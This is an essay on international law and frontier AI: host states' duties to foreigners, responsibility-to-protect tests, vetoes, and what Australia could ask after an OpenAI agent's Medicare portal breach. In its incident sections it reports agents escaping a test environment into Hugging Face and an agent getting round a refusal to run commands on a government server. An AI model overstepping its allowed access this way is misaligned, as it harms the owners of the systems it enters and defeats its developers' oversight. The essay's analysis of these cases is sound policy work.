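Every state exposes foreigners to some danger. Its airliners may crash in other countries, and its laboratories may leak viruses. If creating a risk were a failure in itself, no state would meet its responsibilities, and every government would have grounds for a claim against every other.

Under the law on transboundary harm, a state must take care in proportion to the risk, and it can breach that duty before anyone suffers. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along the San Juan River without first assessing its environmental impact on Nicaragua, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm.

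Applied to frontier AI, this would distinguish between two governments whose companies create the same danger. One tests systems before allowing further development, warns other governments and can halt the work, while the other never assesses the danger. Only the second has clearly failed. This is the most defensible definition of a failure towards people abroad, because outsiders can check whether a government assessed a danger even when they disagree about its size.

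The duty of care sets no maximum level of risk, and neither does the precautionary principle. If a government took every known precaution and a 1 per cent chance of killing 820 million people remained, foreigners could reasonably say that no amount of care made the run acceptable. The law on AI would also have to develop, since the International Law Commission's articles on prevention cover only harm caused through physical consequences.

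### What the evidence shows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the fullest official survey of the science. It was published in February with the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations. According to the report, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also found that AI systems show early signs of the abilities they would need to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it, but not enough for such a loss of control to happen. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes a good test result less reassuring.

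Experts disagree widely about what this implies. Some consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough and bad enough to deserve great effort now. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median specialist said 12 per cent and the median superforecaster about 2 per cent. With a population of 8.2 billion, those estimates imply at least 98 million and at least 17 million expected deaths respectively. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and barely changed their forecasts, which suggests that they do not disagree simply because they have read different things.

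Those forecasts are older than the systems now in use, so the numbers deserve less weight than the failure of superforecasters and specialists to converge. It would be hard to call a government negligent if it examined the evidence and sided with the superforecasters over the specialists. But even the lower estimate is too high for a government to ignore.

The newest evidence comes from accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that pursue a task through many steps on their own, broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaving agents in September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by October the company had told more than 100 organisations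 worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. Because these failures of control actually happened, they are better evidence than a forecast, but they are evidence about break-ins, and nobody died in them.

### A planned training run under three of the tests

Suppose a company announces a training run much larger than any before it, some respected experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, and the host government has no plan to intervene. The Commission wrote its tests for military action, so they apply most directly to whether outsiders could use force to stop the run.

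The training run would not meet the just cause test. Training itself kills nobody, and people would die only if the system turned out to be dangerously capable, someone misused it or lost control of it, and every later safeguard failed. At the planning stage there is no clear evidence that any of this is likely. That could change during the run. If tests on a partly trained version showed that it could organise a mass killing and was evading its developers' controls, and the company carried on regardless, outsiders would have something much closer to the evidence that paragraph 4.21 requires.

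Using force would also fail the test of last resort. ICISS wrote that outsiders may turn to force only when they have fully discharged their responsibility to prevent. With AI, they have hardly begun. Few governments have formally asked a host state for a company's test results or for a hearing before a large run. The best counterargument is urgency, because a run may finish within months and the finished system can then be copied. Urgency can justify skipping a slow measure, but not a letter asking the company to stop at agreed points and share what it finds.

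The requirement of proportional means limits outsiders to the minimum action needed to secure their purpose. If they fear one training run, they should seek to pause that run, not to close the company or destroy the data centre, which may also run software for hospitals and banks. The Commission applied the same limit to effects on the target state's political system, so a demand that the host state change its government or its whole technology policy would go too far.

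None of this makes the planned run acceptable. The run would still justify a request for information, a demand for a hearing and, if the host state agreed, inspection during training. Waiting for a product to go on sale would be a mistake, because both the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach described below involved agents that OpenAI was running in tests.

### When a host state is unwilling or unable

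Outsiders acquire a residual responsibility only if the host state is unwilling or unable to meet its own. ICISS did not define "unwilling or unable" in detail. Lawyers have had to be more specific in the law of self-defence, where Turkey used the same reasoning about armed groups in northern Iraq in 1996 and the United States used it about Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011.

Terranova collects the signs that writers look for in such cases:

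- The government has taken reasonable care to keep armed groups from using its territory.
- It has made the attacks a crime, and it investigates, prosecutes or extradites those responsible.
- It has responded to earlier incidents.
- It has the resources to deal with the group.
- It generally complies with international law.

She argues for dropping the word "unable". She expects armed groups to use AI to launch attacks from poor countries that cannot stop them, and thinks those countries should not lose their protection because they are poor. This answers part of the anti-imperial objection. It would also focus the test on unwillingness, which is what most doubts about rich host states concern.

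The list works fairly well for frontier AI once the references to armed attack are removed. Outsiders could ask whether the host state's law covers the danger, whether officials can find out what is happening inside a laboratory, and whether they act on what they find. A government that has examined the danger and judged it small is not unwilling in the same sense as one that refuses to examine it.

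Companies' voluntary safeguards count in a host state's favour only as far as someone outside the company can verify them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, and most such measures were voluntary. If these measures work, they make people abroad safer, so a state that relies on them has not failed in its responsibility merely because its law does not require them. But a company can drop a voluntary measure when a rival gets ahead, and a government that cannot check whether the measure works cannot know whether it protects people abroad.

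Domestic law is better evidence of willingness. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. But an agent that broke into a foreign government's website without injuring anyone would probably fall outside these definitions. The law also does not require developers to notify the foreign government.

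A host state's inability to stop its rivals' companies does not excuse it from supervising the companies it can reach.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

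The break-in took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept any access.

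OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company told the government on 10 September, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. It later said it had spent the intervening time "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reported. At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age.

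Australia did not respond quickly either. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the incident low-impact. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. A duty to notify would have helped Australia only if staff had been checking the inbox promptly.

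Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agent's dealings with three other public bodies' websites, including the institute's, appeared entirely normal. The tabled documents later showed that this first official account was too mild, because the agent had also tried to get non-public data from the institute.

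On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which also noted that the government had not released the review's findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that ministers plan a dedicated regulator that can impose significant penalties. Ministers are also considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm.

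Existing criminal law had proved poorly suited to the case. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* (2026) reported that the agent had broken no current law and that the police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Marles had said in September that the breach certainly raised the question of illegality, and Australian law does prohibit computer intrusions. But such laws usually require a person who meant to intrude, and there may have been no such person here. The proposed offence would focus on what a company failed to prevent rather than what it intended, much as the Commission's test of just cause covers neglect.

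### What a contained breach does not show

The breach shows that an agent can get round a refusal without being told to, and that its developer may not notice for weeks. It does not show that the agent could have resisted being switched off, spread to other computers or killed anyone. Kwon told the hearing that the intrusion was "not super-sophisticated". The portal was old, and a human hacker of modest skill might have broken into it too.

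How much the breach should raise someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how much more likely such breaches are in a world heading for one. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent should raise it to about 1.2 per cent if she thinks a breach like this is 20 per cent more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in any other, and should leave it unchanged if she thinks breaches are equally likely either way. Nobody knows how much more likely such breaches are, but most plausible values leave the experts about as far apart as before.

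Treating the mild outcome as evidence of safety would be equally wrong. The damage was small largely because the portal held aggregate statistics. The same flaw in a system that controlled a power station could have hurt people. Outsiders know about the case only because the developer searched its own records and reported what it found, so they can infer little from it about laboratories that have not searched.

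### What Australia could ask of the United States

Australia could not rely on the 2005 text, because no atrocity took place. The Commission's cross-border clause offers little more support, since it requires a direct threat to people outside the state and the files contained no patient data. The duty to prevent does not apply to a government with elections, courts and a free press. In his 2003 speech, Haass referred to intolerable acts against other nations, and unauthorised access to health statistics does not meet that description.

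Sovereign obligation fits the case best, because Haass applied it to cyberattacks launched from a state's territory. If the agent was running on American computers, Australia could ask the United States to require developers to contain the agents they test and to promptly notify any government whose systems an agent enters. The United States could object that an accident is not an attack. But a government that has to stop deliberate intruders can reasonably take some care over accidental ones, particularly when the company has already reported more than 100 affected organisations.

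Existing law gives this request some support. In 1949, the International Court of Justice ruled that Albania was responsible when mines in its waters damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. UN member states have also endorsed a voluntary norm that they should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts in cyberspace. Both the ruling and the norm depend on what the government knew. No public account suggests that American officials knew of the Medicare breach before OpenAI reported it, so Australia would struggle to show that the United States broke any rule. Australia could still fairly ask the United States to make arrangements to learn of any future breach.

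Benvenisti's theory would give Australia a weaker claim that is easier to establish. Australia would not have to prove a breach of law or serious damage. Before the United States settled its rules for testing agents on the open internet, it would have to hear from the people abroad whose systems those agents might enter and explain its decision, but it would not have to change its plans.

In public, Australia directed its complaints mainly at the company. Albanese protested to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a parliamentary committee questioned Kwon, who had flown in from the United States. The planned laws, expected to start in 2027 according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), would apply Australian rules to foreign developers. Cunliffe would have little reason to object, because a people is deciding what may happen on its own territory. Such laws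 can still cause trouble abroad. Cyprus Mail reported that Washington had already criticised Australia for banning children under 16 from social media.

Regulating the company also works better for some countries than for others. OpenAI has customers and an office in Australia, so it has reasons to answer a parliamentary committee there. A poorer country with a small market might receive the same email and have no practical way to summon anyone. A claim on the host state would matter more to that country.

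## Who may judge, and whether the judgement can bind the states that matter

Australia took its complaint about the Medicare breach to OpenAI. It would have struggled to find a body able to determine that the United States had failed in a responsibility. The Security Council can find that a situation threatens international peace, but the United States can veto such a resolution. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between two states only if both accept its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given one.

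### Right authority when the accused state has a veto

Under the Commission's test of right authority, anyone who wants to use force must first ask the Security Council. The United States or China would veto a request to act against it, however good the evidence. No court could correct the result because, as the Commission noted, the Charter does not provide for judicial review of the Council's decisions.

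The Commission's appeal for restraint in using the veto would not help, because it exempts cases where a permanent member claims a vital national interest. A government that treats leadership in AI as a matter of national security would make that claim. France and Mexico have since proposed that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. In July 2026 Mexico's representative, speaking also for France, said that 118 states supported this, according to *General Assembly*, the UN's automatic transcript of the morning meeting. But the proposal covers only atrocities, so it would not stop a veto over AI even if all five members accepted it.

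When the Security Council is blocked, the Commission's main fallback is the General Assembly. The Assembly can meet in emergency session within 24 hours, and a recommendation to use force would need a two-thirds majority, or 129 votes if all 193 members voted. The Commission doubted that such a majority would often exist in these cases. The other fallback, a regional organisation, would not help because neither the United States nor China belongs to one that would plausibly attack it.

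The commissioners also wrote that permanent members of the Security Council that insist on keeping their veto have a weaker case for acting outside the UN when another member uses its own. If China vetoed a resolution about a Chinese laboratory, the United States could hardly use that veto to justify acting alone while keeping its own.

### Reasonable prospects against a nuclear power

Even an attack authorised by the Council would have to pass the test of reasonable prospects, which the Commission expected to rule out military action against any permanent member. In paragraph 4.42 the commissioners predicted that such an attack would start a major war. They did not exempt permanent members from their responsibility, so one that massacred its people would still have failed in it, even though other states would be unable to stop it by force.

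The prediction holds for frontier AI. In the earlier example, a training run has a 1 per cent chance of killing 820 million people. Even a strike that removed this danger entirely would do more harm than good if it carried more than a 1 per cent chance of an equally deadly war. A strike probably would not remove all of the danger, because developers can copy a trained model to other sites and companies in other countries could continue similar work.

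The Commission still allowed other kinds of pressure on major powers, citing Indonesia and East Timor as its example. In September 1999, after militias backed by the Indonesian army attacked East Timorese who had voted for independence, the United States suspended military ties and international lenders withheld money. Within days Indonesia agreed to admit an Australian-led force.

That is encouraging, but Indonesia was in a financial crisis and needed the loans. Neither the United States nor China depends on foreign lenders in that way, and each can veto sanctions in the Council. Any economic pressure on them would have to come from states acting alone or in groups.

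The two tests therefore rule out using force against these states, and the veto blocks any sanctions that need the Council's approval. The duty remains, as do the milder claims, for which the Commission did not require the Council's permission. Losing the threat of force also matters less here than it would in a collapsed state, because Washington and Beijing can each halt a training run themselves if outsiders persuade them to.

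### What governments accept and what they enforce

In May 2021 the General Assembly voted to put R2P on its agenda every year and to ask the Secretary-General for an annual report. The resolution passed by 115 votes to 15, with 28 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted in favour, and China and Russia voted against. Many powerful members still spoke against the doctrine during the 2025 debate, according to IPS's *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025).

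The General Assembly debated the responsibility to protect again on 6 July 2026. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *Summary of the 2026 UN General Assembly Plenary Meeting* (2026) counts 50 member states and two regional organisations as speakers, on behalf of 89 countries. The United States, the United Kingdom and Russia spoke, and Mexico spoke for France. China is not listed as a participant. The overwhelming majority of speakers reaffirmed the 2005 commitment, but twenty of them, representing 68 states, raised double standards, particularly over Gaza and the occupied Palestinian territory.

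They were discussing the Secretary-General's eighteenth report on the subject, in which he argues that governments should make preventing atrocities part of their ordinary work instead of waiting for a crisis. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for stronger action to prevent mass atrocities* (2026) reported that António Guterres, in remarks delivered by his chief of staff, admitted that responses are often "too little, too late".

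Eleven speakers, representing 18 states, mentioned the risks of new technologies, including AI. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, they worried about what people might do with the technology. South Korea, for example, warned that it was changing how perpetrators incite, plan and commit atrocities. Concern about how the technology is used is very different from treating the development of a dangerous system as a failure of sovereign responsibility.

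Some governments would resist the longer step. Türkiye's representative welcomed the Secretary-General's clarification that "atrocity crimes" means only the four crimes of 2005, and called that limit essential to keeping broad agreement. Cuba rejected the doctrine altogether, partly because nobody has settled who decides when it applies. According to the UN transcript, Nigeria's representative said a crisis must spread beyond a state's borders before others can invoke the responsibility to protect. This is nearly the reverse of the 2005 text, which covers only a state's own population. But it suggests that a government protective of its sovereignty may find an outside claim easier to accept when the danger crosses borders, as it would with frontier AI.

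Enforcement has been much rarer than endorsement. Its best-known peaceful success came in Kenya, where more than 1,000 people died in violence after the disputed election of December 2007. Kofi Annan led a mediation on behalf of the African Union, and within two months of his arrival the rivals agreed to share power. Apart from Libya, the clearest use of force was in Côte d'Ivoire in 2011, where President Laurent Gbagbo had lost an election and refused to leave. No permanent member of the Security Council was willing to defend him with a veto, and the Council unanimously confirmed that UN peacekeepers could use all necessary means to protect civilians. UN and French helicopters attacked his heavy weapons, and his opponents captured him less than two weeks after the vote.

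Russia vetoed sixteen draft Security Council resolutions on Syria between October 2011 and July 2020, and China joined it in ten of those vetoes. One of the vetoed drafts, in May 2014, would have referred the war to the International Criminal Court, and thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it. The General Assembly could not make that referral, but it did not need Syria's or Russia's consent to set up a body in Geneva in December 2016 to collect and preserve evidence of crimes in Syria. National prosecutors have since used that evidence.

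The army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, and the following year the Council passed a resolution demanding an end to the violence. China and Russia abstained. In July 2026 Myanmar's representative at the UN, who opposes the army, told the Assembly that the army had killed more than 8,100 people since the coup. He asked the Council for a resolution under Chapter VII and for a halt to the flow of arms and jet fuel.

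Since 2022 the Assembly has also met whenever a permanent member casts a veto. Other states can discuss and criticise the veto there, but it still stands. In *Attacks on international shipping in the Gulf have been deeply damaging*, a statement to one such meeting in 2026, the British diplomat James Kariuki regretted the veto of a draft resolution led by Bahrain.

Given this record, there is little hope that outsiders could enforce a wider duty against the United States or China, since governments have not managed to enforce the narrow one against those states' friends. The evidence body for Syria is a more promising model because it separates finding the facts from deciding what to do about them, and only the decision needs the Council.

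### Open societies, closed regimes and a rule for both

Feinstein and Slaughter's duty to prevent would cover almost none of the leading frontier AI developers, because it leaves out both China and governments with internal checks, such as the United States.

Internal checks also protect a state's own citizens rather than the outsiders at risk. American voters might care about a hospital patient in Kenya, but they have less reason to study the danger to her than a danger to their own hospitals.

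Openness helps outsiders learn what is happening, as it did after the Medicare breach, but it creates a problem for any rule that applies only after a known incident. An open society will have more known incidents than a closed one with the same number of accidents, so the state that discloses most could face the most complaints.

A better rule would apply to any state, with an open or closed society, whose developers pass a certain level of capability. ICT4Peace proposes obligations of this kind and argues that rivals could negotiate them because they would be identical for American, Chinese, European and openly available models. But such a rule would fall most heavily on the United States and China, and nobody can force either of them to accept it.

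Nadibaidze (2017), in *The World in Disarray*, saw the same difficulty in Haass's idea of sovereign obligation. States would have to agree on what they owe one another, though no force could supervise their compliance. She added that Russia was unlikely to support the idea unless the United States treated Russia as an equal. China would surely also want equal treatment under a rule on AI.

A universal rule might still win the consent it needs from the United States and China. Each has more to fear from the other's laboratories than from anyone else's, so each could gain from a rule that bound both. China would gain nothing from a rule aimed at closed regimes, and the United States would gain very little from one that exempted China.

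### What Washington and Beijing have said

The two governments have already accepted much of the factual case. In November 2023 both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and calls many of the risks inherently international. The governments have disagreed about what role international bodies should play.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026, 117 states voted to appoint the UN's new scientific panel on AI, and only the United States and one other state voted against. The panel is supposed to summarise research without prescribing policy, so the United States was opposing a body with much less power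 than one that could judge states. The administration did not deny that frontier AI could be dangerous. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to evaluate the most capable models for national security risks and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

China has been friendlier to international institutions. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it supported discussions at the UN about creating an international institution for AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In its proposals, China also insists on respect for sovereignty and on every country's equal right to develop AI. It does not offer to let foreigners inspect its laboratories or penalise it for what happens there.

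China's view of outside judgement on other subjects points the same way. On the afternoon of the 2026 debate on R2P, its ambassador discussed the Human Rights Council. According to the UN's *General Assembly* transcript, he objected to judging human rights in one country by other countries' standards and to using human rights to interfere in states' internal affairs. He was not talking about AI, but an agency with the power to declare that China had neglected a duty to foreigners would invite the same objection, particularly if most of its experts came from the West.

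The United States and China have found it easier to make commitments to each other. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement provided for no inspectors or judge, and it required neither side to give up anything it was known to want. But it shows that each was willing to accept a stated limit on its use of AI when the other accepted the same limit.

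### The kind of sovereignty that a safety limit touches

Governments often answer proposals for international rules by claiming sovereignty over AI. ICT4Peace divides that claim into three kinds. Infrastructure sovereignty is national or regional control of data centres, computing power and cloud services. Capability sovereignty is the ambition to train the most capable systems at home. Regulatory sovereignty is the right to set national rules on deployment, data and content.

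The foundation thinks most infrastructure policy is compatible with international cooperation, because a country may want its own data centres just to keep its services running. It blames regulatory sovereignty for much of the fragmentation between national rules. Only capability sovereignty conflicts with safety, since a government racing to build a frontier system has less reason to accept outside limits.

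ICT4Peace would therefore keep the binding part of any agreement narrow. It would cover loss of control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and that show abilities well beyond those of earlier systems. The lower figure matches the threshold in the 2023 American executive order, which President Trump later revoked. States would still decide almost everything else, including how people may use AI and which industries to support.

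Most countries would give up very little, because they cannot afford to train such a system. The United States and China would be limiting work that their companies are doing or planning. ICT4Peace argues that avoiding an outcome that would endanger every country's development does not meaningfully constrain any country's own development. That is true of the outcome, but a government would have to give up a training run that might have been harmless and profitable, and decide to do so before anyone knew whether it was dangerous.

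A limit on capability would also intrude on the other two kinds of sovereignty. Inspectors would need some access to a company's data centres or their records to verify how much computing power it had used, and the host state would have to write the limit into its own law. These intrusions are smaller than a ban on training, but security officials are likely to notice them first.

The foundation's model is banking. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and left most other banking rules to each country. But the Basel Committee, which sets many of these standards, cannot bind states, and national regulators choose whether to adopt them. They did so after a crisis that had just cost their countries a great deal of money. The precedent therefore supports a narrow common standard better than it supports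 the binding treaty that ICT4Peace wants.

### Who could make each claim

Any government can ask Washington or Beijing for information. It can also raise the matter publicly in the General Assembly, or try to do so in the Security Council, where adding a subject to the agenda takes nine votes and no member can veto it. The UN's scientific panel can compile public information but cannot demand a company's records. ICT4Peace suggests that governments' AI safety institutes agree on a common format for reporting incidents, which would make the answers easier to compare. Such requests are fairly likely to obtain test results that a company would publish anyway, but unlikely to obtain anything a government considers a military secret.

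The most obvious place for a hearing is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states. It could help the 118 countries that belonged to none of the main international AI initiatives in 2024, according to a UN advisory body cited by ICT4Peace. Benvenisti wanted the deciding state itself to listen, so a forum in Geneva is not quite what he had in mind. American agencies already come close to this when they propose regulations, because foreigners can usually submit comments. But a company's decision to begin a training run involves no such procedure unless the law creates one.

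States that want something closer to an impartial ruling could ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on what governments owe foreigners when they permit dangerous AI development. The Assembly requested the court's climate opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto a request on AI. The judges would probably avoid finding a particular state at fault, and the opinion would not be binding, but host governments would find it harder to claim that they owe people abroad nothing.

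Only the states that host the laboratories can allow inspections. Smaller countries can propose inspections and make their cooperation on other matters depend on them, but an agreement that did not include both the United States and China would leave many of the most important laboratories uninspected. ICT4Peace wants to combine limits on dangerous systems with help for poorer countries to gain access to safe ones, which would give those countries a reason to join. This does less to persuade the United States and China, each of which is more likely to accept inspectors if it can send its own to the other.

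Governments can apply economic pressure without anyone's permission, and a few have real leverage. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI systems in its large market. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Such pressure is more likely to change what a company does than what its government wants, and both powers can retaliate against smaller economies. Some states would also oppose such measures in principle. At the debate in July 2026, Indonesia's representative said that lasting prevention comes from dialogue and development, "not coercion or unilateral sanctions".

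Nobody has both the authority and the means to use force. The Council would not authorise it, the Assembly could only recommend it, and the states strong enough to try would risk nuclear war.

### Restraint without a judge

A host state can also limit itself without being found at fault. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest base their case for reassuring adversaries on American self-interest. A government that expected the United States to use powerful AI to destroy it might attack first, and reassuring it could prevent a very damaging war.

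The promise is hard to make believable, because a government that planned to break its word would give the same speech as one that meant to keep it. Patell and Guest therefore look for "costly signals", which either reveal something about a government's intentions or make it harder for the government to change course. A president who makes a public commitment, for example, risks his reputation if he breaks it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments might be unable to punish the United States later if it had become dominant.

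Powerful AI makes this worse in two ways. It could make breaking a promise so rewarding that penalties which look large today would seem trivial. A government's intentions can also change, because its leaders leave office or come to want more as their power grows, so an adversary who trusts one president still has to worry about the next.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for a government to attack a rival's survival, even if it wanted to. The most reliable of these may depend on technology that does not exist. They are more hopeful about uncertainty. Adversaries may doubt that AI can give any country such an advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that it would use it to destroy them. If so, modest reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a war.

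This approach has a clear advantage over the doctrine because the United States would be acting in its own interest and no one would have to judge its conduct. But it covers only a small part of the problem. The restraint applies to what a government would do with powerful AI and does not require anyone to build it more slowly or carefully. The strategy is also aimed at adversaries strong enough to start a war, so it offers little to a country like Kenya.

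A host state could use similar methods to reassure people about accidents. Congress could require developers to stop a training run when test results reached a published danger level, and to notify other governments within a fixed number of days. A later Congress could repeal the law, but only openly, so foreign governments would know the commitment had ended.
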